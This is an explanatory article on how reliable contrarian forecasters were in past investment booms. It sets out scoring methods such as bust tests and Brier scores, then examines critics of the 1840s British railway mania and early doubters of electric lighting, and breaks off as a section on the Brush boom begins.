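# How reliable have contrarian technology forecasters been in past investment booms?

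## What does it mean to be right about an investment boom?

An investment boom is a rapid rise in investment and share prices in one sector of the economy, often a sector built on a new technology. Britain had a railway boom in the 1840s, and electric lighting, radio, the internet and cryptocurrency have each had at least one since. Most booms have dissenters, or contrarians, who publicly contradict the prevailing view of the technology or its shares during the boom. In 2026 the argument is about artificial intelligence, and both sides cite the past. Some people say crowds always get carried away by new technology, and others say the doubters always turn out to be wrong. Whether the dissenters have a good record depends on what counts as being right, because a person can be right about a technology and wrong about the companies that make it.

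### Shares, debt and a sector index

A company can fund an expensive project by selling shares, which are small slices of ownership, or by borrowing, often through bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Lenders are promised interest and repayment, but shareholders are not. Shareholders gain if the company pays out part of its profit as dividends or if the share price rises, and that price moves with what buyers expect the company to earn in future. When a company fails, ordinary shareholders come after creditors, bondholders and holders of preferred shares (a class with a prior claim), according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Common Stock*.

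Suppose a railway company sells £40 million of shares, borrows £60 million and spends all of it on a line. Traffic is lower than expected, the company cannot pay its interest, and a buyer takes the line for £50 million. The lenders recover £50 million of their £60 million and the shareholders get nothing. The trains keep running, and the new owner, who paid half of what the line cost to build, can make a profit at fares that did not cover the builder's interest.

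Investors follow a whole sector through an index. *Market Indices*, published by the SEC, the American regulator of share markets, describes an index as tracking a "basket" of shares that represents a market or sector. If the index goes from 100 to 300, the basket has tripled in price. Indices can distort our judgment of old warnings in two ways. Most leave out dividends, so they understate what long-term shareholders earned. And an index that a historian assembles afterwards from the companies that survived leaves out the shareholders who lost everything.

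### Claims about the technology and claims about the money

A technology claim is about what a technology will be able to do and how widely people will use it, while a financing claim is about whether its investors will get their money back. The technology claim "Most homes will have a radio in ten years" and the financing claim "Anyone who buys radio shares at this price will lose money" can both be true.

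Debt is one reason, as the railway example shows. Another is the price that investors paid. Suppose a company earns £1 a share, and investors pay £100 a share because they expect earnings to reach £10 and think ten times earnings is a fair price. If earnings rise fivefold to £5, the business has done very well, but at ten times earnings the share is worth only £50. Some historical evidence suggests that booms tend to go wrong in this way. According to the economist Carlota Perez's study of five major bubbles, as reported in *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015), investors recognised in advance which innovations would be transformative but may have paid too much for them.

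Putting the two claims together gives four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the speaker predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | Wide use, falling shares | Wide use, falling shares |
| Right on the technology only | Wide use, rising shares | Wide use, falling shares |
| Right on the financing only | Little use, falling shares | Wide use, falling shares |
| Wrong on both | Little use, falling shares | Wide use, rising shares |

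Forecasters who were right only about the financing are the hardest to score. They said that the invention was useless and that its shares would therefore collapse. The shares did collapse, but for another reason, and the forecasters were remembered as prophets. Many dissenters made only one of the two claims and can be scored only on that one. A banker who warned about share prices in a boom but never mentioned the machines has no record on technology.

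### Which statements count

A statement has to meet four conditions to earn a score.

- It carries a date.
- The speaker made it before the market's peak. After the peak, falling prices are news and anyone can report them.
- It survives in its original form, such as the newspaper, book, letter or transcript in which it first appeared.
- It is specific enough to fail, meaning that a reader can say in advance what would prove it wrong.

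These conditions have a precedent. After a number of officials said that nobody had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer looked for people who had. In *No One Saw This Coming* (2009), he included analysts only if they gave reasons, connected a fall in house prices to a recession, made the prediction personally and in public, and gave some timing for it. Twelve analysts qualified, and several famous candidates did not.

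Besides the four conditions above, Bezemer required that a forecaster's reasoning be visible. Lucky guessers reach their guesses in many different ways, so if the people who turned out to be right share a theory, the theory probably deserves some credit. This argument is sensible but limited, because Bezemer searched only among people whose predictions had come true. That excluded the analysts who held the same theory and spent the 1990s expecting crises that never happened.

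Even among the twelve, some warnings were much easier to prove wrong than others. In 2005 the economist Nouriel Roubini wrote that real home prices would probably fall by at least 30% within three years, which anyone could have checked against a house-price index in 2008. In 2007 the stockbroker Peter Schiff wrote, "There will be an economic collapse," a prediction that could never be proved wrong because it had no deadline.

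### The bust test, the warning-day test and lead time

A financing warning passes the bust test if the sector's shares then fell by at least half from their peak within five years. Goetzmann used the same size of fall and the same five years to count crashes in the world's stock markets, but measured from the end of the boom period. The bust test will find somewhat more busts because it measures from the peak, the highest point available. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) uses stricter definitions. It counts a bubble in the American market as a whole only when the crash wiped out all of the preceding gain, and in a single industry only when prices doubled within twelve months and halved in the next twelve. None of these thresholds is the correct one, but the choice should be made before checking which warnings pass.

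The warning-day test is whether prices later fell below their level on the day of the warning, which is closer to what an investor would want to know. Lead time is the gap between the warning and the peak.

The two tests can disagree. For example, in an invented sector of airship companies, the index rises from 100 in Year 1 to 300 in Year 3, peaks at 400 in Year 4, then falls to a low of 160 in Year 6. One bear (someone who expects prices to fall) gives a warning in Year 1, and another does so in Year 3.

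| Warning | Index that day | Lead time | Fall from peak | Bust test | Warning-day test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 3 years | 60% | Pass | Fail |
| Year 3 | 300 | 1 year | 60% | Pass | Pass |

The Year 1 bear correctly predicted a crash. Yet a shareholder who ignored the warning and sold at the bottom still made 60%. Someone who acted on it by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, would have sold at 100 and needed 400 to buy the shares back at the peak.

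An early warning quickly loses its value as prices keep rising. If the index peaks at *k* times its level on the day of the warning, it must fall by more than 1 − 1/*k* to drop below that level. The fall has to exceed one half if the index has doubled since the warning, and three quarters if it has quadrupled. A sector that rises by 50% a year doubles in about twenty months, so a fall of one half would not bring the index below its warning-day level if the warning came any earlier than that before the peak.

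The bust test can credit people who warned far too early, so lead time has to be reported with it. The warning-day test sets no minimum size of fall, so in a volatile market a warning can pass because the index slipped from 100 to 99 the following week, even if the index then tripled. Passing both tests with a short lead time counts for much more than passing either alone. Dividends can also change the result in a close case, since a shareholder who collected them for years may be ahead even if the price is a little below its warning-day level.

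### How the record misleads

Some of the best-known wrong predictions about technology are fakes. In 1985, the TRW Corporation ran magazine advertisements with photographs of people who had supposedly misjudged the future. One was Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office in 1899, beside the words "Everything that can be invented has been invented." Samuel Sass, a retired General Electric librarian, did not believe the quotation and asked TRW for its source, as he recounts in *A Patently False Patent Myth* (1989). The company's advertising manager named two collections of silly predictions. The 1984 collection cited a 1981 one by Chris Morgan and David Langford, which gave no source.

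Sass then read Duell's actual report for 1899. In it Duell asked Congress to help inventors and showed that patents had grown from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, which suggests he did not think invention was over. Barry Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented* includes a remark Duell made three years later, predicting that all earlier advances would look insignificant next to those of the new century. The legend is older than Duell's time in office. The earliest close version that O'Toole (2023) could find, in *Anecdote Origin*, is from a New York trade journal of 1883. It concerns an unnamed patent examiner who had resigned some forty years before, convinced that the work would soon run out, and taken up portrait painting.

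Thomas Watson of IBM is often quoted as saying in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Fred Shapiro, the editor of a dictionary of quotations, wrote in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest record he could find was in the same 1981 book by Morgan and Langford, and asked readers for anything older. IBM believes the line garbles what Thomas Watson Jr. told its shareholders in April 1953, which was that the company had shown plans for one model, the 701, to some 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and received 18. The memo in which the telegraph company Western Union dismisses the telephone is a fabrication, according to Wondermark's *True Stuff*. Chauncey Depew, the telegraph magnate in the story, was a railway lawyer in 1876, the year on the memo, and joined Western Union's board only in 1881.

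All of these fakes make people who doubted a technology look more foolish than they were, so counting them would be unfair to the doubters.

Selective memory mostly favours people who warned of financial losses. Bezemer pointed out that with enough commentators guessing at random, somebody will have predicted nearly anything, and that people forget the wrong guesses and repeat the right ones. If 1,000 pundits each predicted by coin toss every January whether shares would fall that year, about 31 of them would be right five years running. People's memory of booms is biased too. Goetzmann argued that attention to a few spectacular crashes leads observers to overestimate how often booms end in one. Avoiding these biases means starting from a list that somebody drew up before the outcome was known, or from everyone who made a forecast, and both are hard to find for old booms.

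Some forecasters give the same warning every year, a problem Bezemer calls the "stopped clock syndrome". Kurt Richebächer, an investment newsletter writer and one of the twelve analysts, said in 2001 that the American housing bubble would implode "in the foreseeable future". He was still predicting a recession in 2006, the year house prices began to fall. His timing was excellent if judged on the 2006 warning, but his 2001 warning came about five years early. When a forecaster repeats a warning, it is fair to measure the lead time from the first one.

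Vague predictions get credit for events that their makers never had in mind. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, a large group of prominent economists in the years before 2008 predicted a crisis that never came, and their warnings drew attention away from the one that did. If they had said only that trouble was ahead, they would now seem to have been right.

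### Calibration and the Brier score

Grading forecasts only as right or wrong is crude because it treats a hesitant warning the same as a confident one. If forecasters state probabilities, we can also measure their calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches the share of their forecasts that come true. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

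In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened. When the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is consistent with their forecasts. When they put it at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasters knew something about rain, since it rained more often when they gave it a higher chance, but they were far too confident in their high forecasts.

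The same paper introduced what is now the standard score for such forecasts. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who was always certain and always wrong. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2.)

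Imagine five booms, two of which end in a bust, and three forecasters who each give the chance of a bust beforehand.

| Forecaster | Chance given to the two that went bust | Chance given to the three that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent bear | 90% | 90% | 0.49 |
| Cautious | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Discerning | 70% | 20% | 0.06 |

The permanent bear, who gave every boom a 90% chance of going bust, was off by 0.1 on each of the two busts and by 0.9 on each of the other three booms. The squared errors add up to 2.45, for an average of 0.49. This forecaster confidently predicted both busts but still did worse than someone who said 50% every time, whose average would be 0.25. The cautious forecaster, who said 40% every time, is perfectly calibrated because 40% of the booms went bust, but cannot tell a dangerous boom from a safe one.

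Statisticians measure those two qualities separately by splitting the score into parts. In a worked example by the forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa, 64 forecasts score 0.199, where lower is better. Giving the overall average every time would score 0.249. The forecaster's ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones lowers that by 0.061, and imperfect calibration raises it by 0.012.

Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score. Brier wrote that a forecaster who hopes to beat the system with nothing but zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". Suppose a bear thinks a bust is 70% likely. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better.

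Public argument about booms rewards certainty. Richebächer called a recession and falling asset prices "inevitable", which literally means a probability of 100%. A newsletter that said 70% would probably have sold fewer copies. Few critics of past booms gave probabilities, and hindsight would bias any percentages assigned to their words now. That leaves the bust test, the warning-day test and the lead time for judging their forecasts.

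## What did critics of the British railway boom get right?

The British railway boom of the 1840s is a good first test of contrarian forecasters because many people warned against it at the time, in newspapers and journals that survive. Most of these critics correctly expected railways to transform the country. They also expected trouble for investors, who lost heavily, but the best-known critics expected it for the wrong reason.

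### The boom and the crash

Railway companies needed an act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament approved each year roughly measures how eager promoters were. According to Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Parliament approved 91 miles in 1843 and 4,538 in 1846. By 1850 the figure had fallen to 8. For the boom years, the table also shows miles in service and revenue per mile, both from Odlyzko (2012), *The Railway Mania*.

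| Year | Miles approved | Miles in service | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,127 | £2,560 |

Railway spending came later than the excitement because investors put down a small deposit on each share and paid the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Over 1845–51, the boom absorbed a total of about 30% of one year's GDP, according to *Bagehot's giant bubble failure* (Odlyzko, 2023).

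The best-known index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) uses a different index, which peaked on 8 August 1845 and fell 66% by April 1850. On either measure, the sector had a bust within five years. The 1849 low was the lowest point of the decade, so any warning about railway shares from the 1840s passes the warning-day test, however early it came. Good warnings therefore have to be distinguished from lucky ones by their lead time and the critics' reasons.

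The British railway network grew from 6,890 miles in service in 1851 to about 24,000 in the early 1920s. In 1855 *The Economist* called railways an honour to the age, but added that "commercially, they are great failures".

### The earlier boom, which paid

Investors in 1845 remembered an earlier railway boom, which had begun in 1835 and 1836 and had also drawn sceptics. The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that it seemed absurd to expect both the Great Western Railway and the London and Southampton to pay. A few months later John Ramsay McCulloch, the most prominent British economist of the period, doubted that even half of the planned lines would give a decent return, at least for some time. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) points out that their doubts were reasonable. Promoters were extrapolating from a single large line of 30 miles, and most of the new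 lines ended up costing about twice the original estimates.

Share prices supported the sceptics for several years. In January 1840, a large group of lines, excluding three of the strongest, was worth £14.9 million, although shareholders had put in £18.0 million. Some shareholders paid other people to take their shares so that they could escape future calls. Then the lines opened and attracted passengers. An investor who had bought one London and Southampton share, paid every call and taken up every new issue had put in £95.50 by the end of 1843 and owned shares worth £172. By late 1844, that investor was earning nearly 10% a year in dividends on the money invested, when government bonds paid about 3%. Most lines did less well, and Odlyzko calls the overall result satisfactory rather than triumphant. Mill and McCulloch had still been wrong, and both of the railways that Mill doubted were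 paying very well by the end of 1843.

This history made the warnings of the 1840s easier to dismiss. When *The Times* attacked the new boom in the autumn of 1845, one reader replied that the old companies were "triumphant successes". People had also seen railway shares fall during construction and recover once the trains ran. When prices fell after 1845, many observers blamed the companies' calls on shareholders for more capital and expected a rebound as soon as building stopped.

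The earlier boom also changed what critics argued about. In the 1830s, serious sceptics mostly asked whether railways would attract enough passengers. Odlyzko finds that this question had almost vanished from public debate by 1845. He does not claim to know why, but the obvious explanation is that the earlier railways had attracted enough passengers.

### Fears that the money would run out

On 1 July 1845 *The Times* ran an editorial asking where all the money for the planned railways would come from. It followed this with months of warnings and ridicule, and reprinted "The Glenmutchkin Railway", William Aytoun's comic story about two idlers who promote a worthless line in the Highlands. Within months other journals were crediting *The Times* with bursting the bubble.

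Yet its editors expected railways to be profitable. A leader in March 1846 imagined a system that in thirty years would have a capital of £1,000 million and an income of £50 million. Reaching that capital would take about £33 million a year, the average that investors spent in 1846–49, with ruinous results. The editors objected to plans to spend £70 million a year or more. Railway capital reached £1,000 million only in 1890, and net earnings did not reach £50 million until just before the First World War.

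One editorial came closer to predicting losses. It said that not one in ten of the new projects could be completed for years to come, and that fewer than half of those would pay "the first shareholders" more than government bonds for many years. Odlyzko thinks this phrase referred to the 1830s, when many original shareholders sold in despair before their lines began to pay. On that reading, the warning did not apply to later buyers. He may be right about what the writer meant, but a reader who took the editorial literally and stayed out of the new schemes made a good decision.

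James Wilson, the founder and editor of *The Economist*, had a better argument. On 4 October 1845 he estimated that Britain generated about £60 million a year for all new investment, and that railways could safely take only part of it. He argued that anything more would push up wages, interest rates and imports, as the wars against Napoleon had done. Some of this happened. Wages and materials cost the railways more than their engineers had expected, partly because the lines were competing for them, and many people partly blamed railway spending for the severe financial panic of autumn 1847. Some readers misread Wilson and cited his £60 million as a safe amount for railways alone.

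Wilson did not expect the finished lines to lose money either. In the same issue he wrote that it was hard to say where a railway "might not ultimately be profitable". In late November he advised owners of shares in established lines to hold on. Campbell and Turner's index fell from 1,623 at the end of that month to a low of 673 in 1850, so a typical shareholder who took the advice had lost nearly 59% by then, not counting dividends. Wilson's son-in-law, Walter Bagehot, later recorded Wilson's belief that his warnings had "saved several men their fortunes". The warnings may have done so if those men had been about to buy into new schemes.

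James Morrison, a Member of Parliament who had made a fortune as a clothing wholesaler, thought railways were natural monopolies that would overcharge the public and make too much money. He wanted Parliament to limit their profits to 6 or 7% of capital. In the autumn of 1846 he worked with *The Times* on a series of letters, signed "Cato", complaining that British lines had cost far more than they should have. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, describes the letters as a joint effort to change government policy.

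Morrison forecast the industry's size remarkably well. In an 1846 pamphlet he suggested that in 20 or 30 years railways might have £560 million of capital earning 5%, or £28 million a year. Capital reached £560 million in 1872 and operating profits reached £28 million in 1875, when the return was a little under 5%. In 1847 he told Parliament that half of the approved lines could never be built, which was about right. Parliament approved roughly 9,800 miles in 1844–48, and the network grew by about 4,800 miles between 1843 and 1851. But he does not seem to have noticed that shareholders expected profits on the scale of his forecast by 1850 or 1851. Soon after the crash, even a 6% return, the ceiling he had wanted, was a long way off.

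Critics who feared a shortage of capital generally said Britain could afford to invest £20–30 million a year in railways. Actual spending averaged £33 million, fairly close to their limit, yet investors still lost money.

### The few who doubted the profits

The earliest clear warning that Odlyzko has found came from the *Era*, a small weekly that was the official paper of the pub-keepers' association and specialised in sport and entertainment. Its business columnist had urged railway shareholders to hold on during the slump of the early 1840s, but began to warn of a bubble around 1844, when the boom was only starting, and later predicted ruin for the new schemes. The columnist was therefore optimistic when shares were cheap and pessimistic when they were expensive, which is rarer than always being pessimistic. However, the columnist offered opinions without calculations, and the rest of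 the press largely ignored them.

In mid-1844, as Odlyzko recounts, the banking writer John Fullarton also warned that the public's appetite for speculation was "only suppressed" and would return. He suggested that speculators would turn to railways, but he expected them to be foreign ones. His prediction is too vague to score because it had no deadline and did not say that owners of British railway shares would lose money.

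In 1846 McCulloch praised railways as "all but miraculous" but wrote that a very large proportion of the schemes then before Parliament "can hardly fail of being ruinous to their projectors". He was right this time, but he had been saying much the same since 1832 and had been wrong about the lines of the 1830s. He also gave no figures to show why 1846 was different.

In October 1846 Dionysius Lardner, a famous populariser of science, published an anonymous survey of railways in the *Edinburgh Review*. He observed that the companies approved in 1845 planned to spend about £16,000 a mile, although existing lines had cost £35,000. He estimated that the new lines would cost £30,000 a mile, which was nearly right.

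Lardner then asked how much the public would have to spend if all the approved lines opened. Existing railways had annual revenue of about £3,000 a mile, which gave an average profit of about 5%. For 9,000 miles to do equally well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year, and the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He remarked that the subject "opens many curious and interesting views" and moved on. The passage is about 200 words of a 25,000-word article, and Lardner never told shareholders they would lose money.

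Hardly any reviewers noticed the passage. Lardner's reputation probably hurt its reception once people guessed he was the author. He had been the most prominent doubter of transatlantic steam travel shortly before steamships made the crossing in 1838, apparently because he relied on outdated figures for engine efficiency. Two years later he ran away to Paris with another man's wife. Odlyzko suspects that living abroad, outside respectable British society, helped Lardner see the boom more clearly. This is a guess, but at least two American writers did understand the passage.

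Between 1847 and 1849 Robert Lucas Nash, a pioneer of financial analysis, went through the accounts of individual railways and identified the problems that later hurt them. His work did little to bring prices down. Arthur Smith's 1848 pamphlet *The Bubble of the Age* made a much more popular accusation, that railways earned no profits and paid dividends out of new investors' money. Nash called the claim that they earned no profit "preposterous", and Odlyzko agrees. New investment had largely dried up by the early 1850s, yet the main lines that Smith attacked went on paying dividends, though smaller ones.

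Richard Cort had made the same accusation in the 1830s. He was silent during the boom. In 1849, after frauds by George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, were exposed, Cort published a pamphlet saying he had been right all along. His case shows why a warning has to come before the peak to count.

### The demand calculation

Odlyzko argues that anyone who could do simple arithmetic could have seen the losses coming, because promoters already had a method for predicting a railway's revenue. They hired traffic takers, who estimated how much traffic the local roads carried and worked out what a railway would earn from it. The method had a good record. The London and Southampton projected revenue of £344,285 a year when it was planning its line in 1833–34, and a coach operator's figures from 1837 would have raised this to £354,935. Actual revenue in 1845 was about halfway between the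 two.

Traffic takers applied the method to one line at a time, but Odlyzko applies it to the whole country. The government taxed coaches on their licensed capacity, so it knew how many seats were on the roads. For example, a coach licensed to carry 15 passengers the 112 miles from London to Birmingham every day offered 112 × 365 × 15 = 613,200 passenger-miles a year. The statistician George Porter had added up all such licences for the end of 1834, excluding services within Scotland and Ireland.

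1. The licensed coaches offered 597 million passenger-miles a year. Porter assumed that they ran 60% full, which gives 358 million.
2. Traffic takers in the 1830s assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the coaches it replaced, which gives about 717 million.
3. At the usual estimate of two old pence a mile, with 240 pence to the pound, passengers would pay just under £6 million.
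4. Adding Scotland raises this to about £7 million, but the approved railways would have covered only about three quarters of the coach traffic, which brings it back to about £6 million.
5. In 1845 railways earned £56 from freight for every £100 from passengers. The same ratio gives a little over £3 million from freight.

The total is about £9 million a year. By 1851 the traffic takers' separate forecasts for the approved lines added up to at least £24 million, partly because rival lines each counted the same coach passengers.

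Investors expected to have between £200 million and £400 million invested in railways by about 1850 and hoped for dividends of 10%, or £20–40 million a year. If running costs took a third of revenue, which was optimistic, the railways would need revenue of £30–60 million a year to pay those dividends. Their revenue in 1845 was £6 million.

Revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, less than half the lowest figure investors needed. The network's 6,890 miles had cost about £35,100 each, or £242 million altogether. Running costs took about half of revenue, which left roughly £7 million, a return of 3%. That is close to the average dividend of about 2.8% that ordinary railway shares paid in the decade from 1849.

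Odlyzko's own £9 million estimate was also too low, as the railways earned 60% more. Passenger revenue was only about a quarter above his estimate, but freight brought in £6.9 million, more than twice what his method allowed. The method assumed no economic growth, but the economy grew. Still, for the boom to pay, revenue would have had to be more than three times the estimate.

A more serious objection is that nobody seems to have published this calculation during the boom. Odlyzko chose the method with hindsight, and an optimist in 1845 could have replied that railway mileage had already grown tenfold between 1833 and 1843. Odlyzko concedes that the case was less conclusive in mid-1845, when Parliament had approved fewer lines, and says that investors could have been certain only by mid-1846, a year after the market peaked. The calculation is therefore better evidence that investors were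 wrong to keep paying for new lines in 1846 and 1847 than that they were foolish to buy shares at the market's peak.

### Were the investors irrational?

Odlyzko thinks investors in the British railway boom neglected demand. He describes a "collective hallucination" that took in well-informed people such as Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, and he finds the same neglect behind the fibre-optic networks of the internet boom.

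Campbell and Turner tested the popular belief that naive investors inflated the boom, using Parliament's printed lists of subscribers to new railway companies. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, supplied 1.2% of the capital, while merchants supplied 30.7% and directors of established railways 15.3%. At least 30.6% of the Scottish subscribers already owned bank shares. Inexperienced investors made worse choices, but there were too few of them to have caused the boom. The insiders do not look like swindlers either, because members of the committees promoting new lines tended to put their own money into railways that did worse in the long run.

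The 1846 list, from the height of the boom, covers only people who had subscribed £2,000 or more, so it leaves out small investors. Even complete lists could not show that investors had thought about demand. A merchant might know a lot about cotton and bank shares without ever asking how many train journeys the public would have to make.

Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, found that investors predicted short-term changes in dividends well and longer-term changes badly. That fits the timing of dividends, which on average kept rising on the established lines until July 1847, two years after share prices peaked. Investors who judged railways by their latest dividends therefore had good news until shortly before the collapse. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, found little evidence that prices had risen and fallen because large-scale adoption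 of railways became more likely, which would change how investors valued risk.

### Enthusiasts and people who disliked railways

Charles Mackay is famous for *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, a book about manias first published in 1841. During the railway boom he edited the newspaper *Glasgow Argus*. On 2 October 1845 he told readers that the South Sea Bubble of 1720 had been "the mania of a deluded people", but that the foundation of railways was "broad and secure". Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, found from his editorials that he expected well over 100,000 miles of line, at least four times as many as Britain ever had. Mackay later changed his mind about some railway policies, but never about the industry's profits. The 1852 edition of his book covers the boom in a single footnote that omits his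 part in it.

Most enthusiasts were less extreme. They wanted 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway, and investors were counting on revenue of about £60 million by around 1850. Britain eventually built a network of that size, and its railways earned £109 million in 1905. The enthusiasts had understood how large the industry could become, but the growth they expected within about six years took about sixty.

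By 1845 hardly anyone doubted that the technology worked, and fears that tunnels would suffocate passengers had faded. The remaining opponents did not want railways even if they worked. Colonel Sibthorp, a Member of Parliament, opposed every railway company because he thought they violated property rights. William Wordsworth wrote a sonnet against a line into the Lake District. Neither man made a forecast, so their views can't be scored for accuracy.

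Some opponents predicted that railways would reduce the demand for horses, and that this would harm fox hunting and the cavalry. Supporters expected the same drop in demand but welcomed it, because land that fed horses could feed people instead. Demand for horses actually rose, because railways needed them to carry people and goods to and from the stations.

Some critics of the boom also underestimated how far railways would spread. In September 1843 *The Economist* reported that most of England's great lines were "already executed". Satirists mocked the idea of a railway through Strathfillan, a remote Scottish valley, but two railways ran through it by 1894.

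### The scores

| Who | When | Technology | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *Era* | About 1844 | Right | Right, without figures | About a year before the peak |
| *The Times* | July 1845 | Right | Right to warn, wrong reason | About five weeks before, at most |
| Wilson | October–November 1845 | Right | Partly right on new schemes, wrong on old shares | Two to four months after |
| Mackay | October 1845 | Right on wide use, far too high on mileage | Wrong | About two months after |
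| Morrison | 1846–47 | Right | Wrong, expected high profits | At least six months after |
| McCulloch | 1837 and 1846 | Right | Wrong in 1837, right in 1846 | Eight years before, then a year after |
| Lardner | October 1846 | Right | Right, but only by implication | More than a year after |
| Nash | 1847–49 | No claim | Right | At least a year after |

Only the *Era* and *The Times* warned before the peak, so only they pass the bust test. They also pass the warning-day test. *The Times* had also opposed the boom of the 1830s, which was profitable. Wilson was unlucky, because share prices stayed near their high for about two months and began to slide just as his October article appeared. McCulloch first warned in 1832, so his lead time should be counted as thirteen years.

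The rule against warnings after the peak is harsh here. Someone who read Lardner in October 1846 was too late to sell at the top, but companies had not yet spent most of the money for the new lines, and shareholders could still vote to abandon a project. Many did abandon lines, though usually because they could not raise the money.

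## Who doubted electricity, and who doubted the companies selling it?

In 1879 several leading engineers doubted that electricity could ever light an ordinary room at a reasonable price, whereas hardly anyone in 1845 had doubted that trains worked. Thomas Edison proved the engineers wrong within a few years. Other critics accepted that electric light worked but distrusted the companies selling it, and they were much more accurate. So were the critics of American power companies in the 1920s, although they said little about when share prices would fall.

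### Dividing the light

Inventors in the 1870s had two ways of making light from electricity, which Higgs described for general readers in *The Electric Light in Its Practical Application* (1879). An arc lamp sends current across a gap between two carbon rods. An incandescent lamp sends it through a thin, badly conducting strip until the strip glows. Arc lamps already lit some streets and railway stations, but they were too bright, harsh and noisy for a sitting room, according to *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025). To compete with gas indoors, engineers had to split the power that fed one bright lamp among many small ones, which they called "subdividing" the light.

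William Preece, the Post Office's chief electrician, argued early in 1879 that subdivision was a delusion, because each lamp would dim so quickly as others joined the circuit. A simplified version of the reasoning goes like this:

1. A generator supplies a fixed voltage *E*. The generator and the wires have a resistance *ρ*, and each lamp has a resistance *r*.
2. If *n* lamps sit side by side on separate branches, each produces heat of *E*²*r* / (*r* + *nρ*)².
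3. When *nρ* is much larger than *r*, doubling the number of lamps cuts the heat in each one to about a quarter. The light falls even faster, because a cooler strip turns less of its heat into light.

Stringing the lamps together in a single chain does not help, since the heat in each is then *E*²*r* / (*ρ* + *nr*)².

The algebra is right, but step 3 depends on *nρ* being large compared with *r*. Suppose the generator and wires have a resistance of 0.01 ohms. If each lamp has a resistance of 1 ohm, a hundred lamps connected in parallel each give only about a quarter of the heat that one would give alone. If each has a resistance of 100 ohms, they give 98% of it. Getting the same result with the 1-ohm lamps would take wires with a hundred times as much copper and a generator with a hundredth of the resistance.

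Edison therefore wanted a lamp with a high resistance, which needs a higher voltage but draws less current for the same power. In October 1879 he made one with a thin carbon filament in a glass bulb with almost no air in it, and he showed a set of them to the public at the end of the year. Preece had made the same kind of mistake as Dionysius Lardner, who judged transatlantic steamships by outdated engines, because both applied sound principles to the equipment they knew.

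Like Preece, W. H. Stone doubted the electric light. In 1879 he published two articles in the *Popular Science Review*, the second of which, in June, was titled "The Collapse of the Electric Light". Ptak (2008), a bookseller, thinks Stone was correct in a limited way, because Edison had no good lamp until later that year. That is fair to Stone's description of electric lighting at the time, but his title also forecast a collapse, and that forecast was wrong. Higgs, who had the same evidence, admitted that electric lighting was in its infancy and that speculators had exaggerated its progress. He still expected people to adopt it for many important purposes "in no distant future", and eventually for general use.

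### What Parliament heard

In the spring of 1879 the House of Commons appointed a committee chaired by the chemist Lyon Playfair. According to UK Parliament's *Lighting by Electricity*, the committee was to consider whether towns should adopt electric lighting and whether gas companies should be able to supply it. Its *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity* came out in June.

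Some scientific witnesses expected more of electricity than the lamp makers did. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought waterfalls could one day power distant towns. The committee reported the view that current might drive machines by day and feed lamps at night. Most investors made worse forecasts three years later, because power turned out to matter more than light. Playfair also stayed curious. He asked to visit Edison's laboratory on 27 October, days after Edison's successful test, according to the Rutgers catalogue entry for the *Letter from Lyon Playfair to Thomas Alva Edison*.

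Collections of bad predictions often quote a parliamentary committee as calling Edison's lamp "good enough for our Transatlantic friends" but unworthy of the attention of practical or scientific men. They usually date the remark to 1878, but the Commons didn't appoint Playfair's committee until 1879. Unless somebody finds the remark in a document of the time, it is as doubtful as the quotations attributed to Duell and Watson.

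Preece changed his mind after seeing Edison's full system at the Paris exhibition of 1881, and said publicly that Edison had solved the problem. Edison opened his power station in Manhattan on 4 September 1882. But gas remained cheaper for decades, and Kennedy and Delargy report that the number of British gas customers tripled between 1890 and 1914. Gas shareholders, who used to sell on rumours of electric light, had overestimated how quickly it would replace gas.

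### The Brush boom

The first British electricity boom involved the Anglo-American Brush company, which bought the rights outside North America to Charles Brush's arc lighting system. Brush, an inventor from Cleveland, Ohio, had about 80% of the American arc lighting market in 1881. Anglo-American Brush sold exclusive territories to other companies, many of which sold shares to the public and resold parts of their territory.

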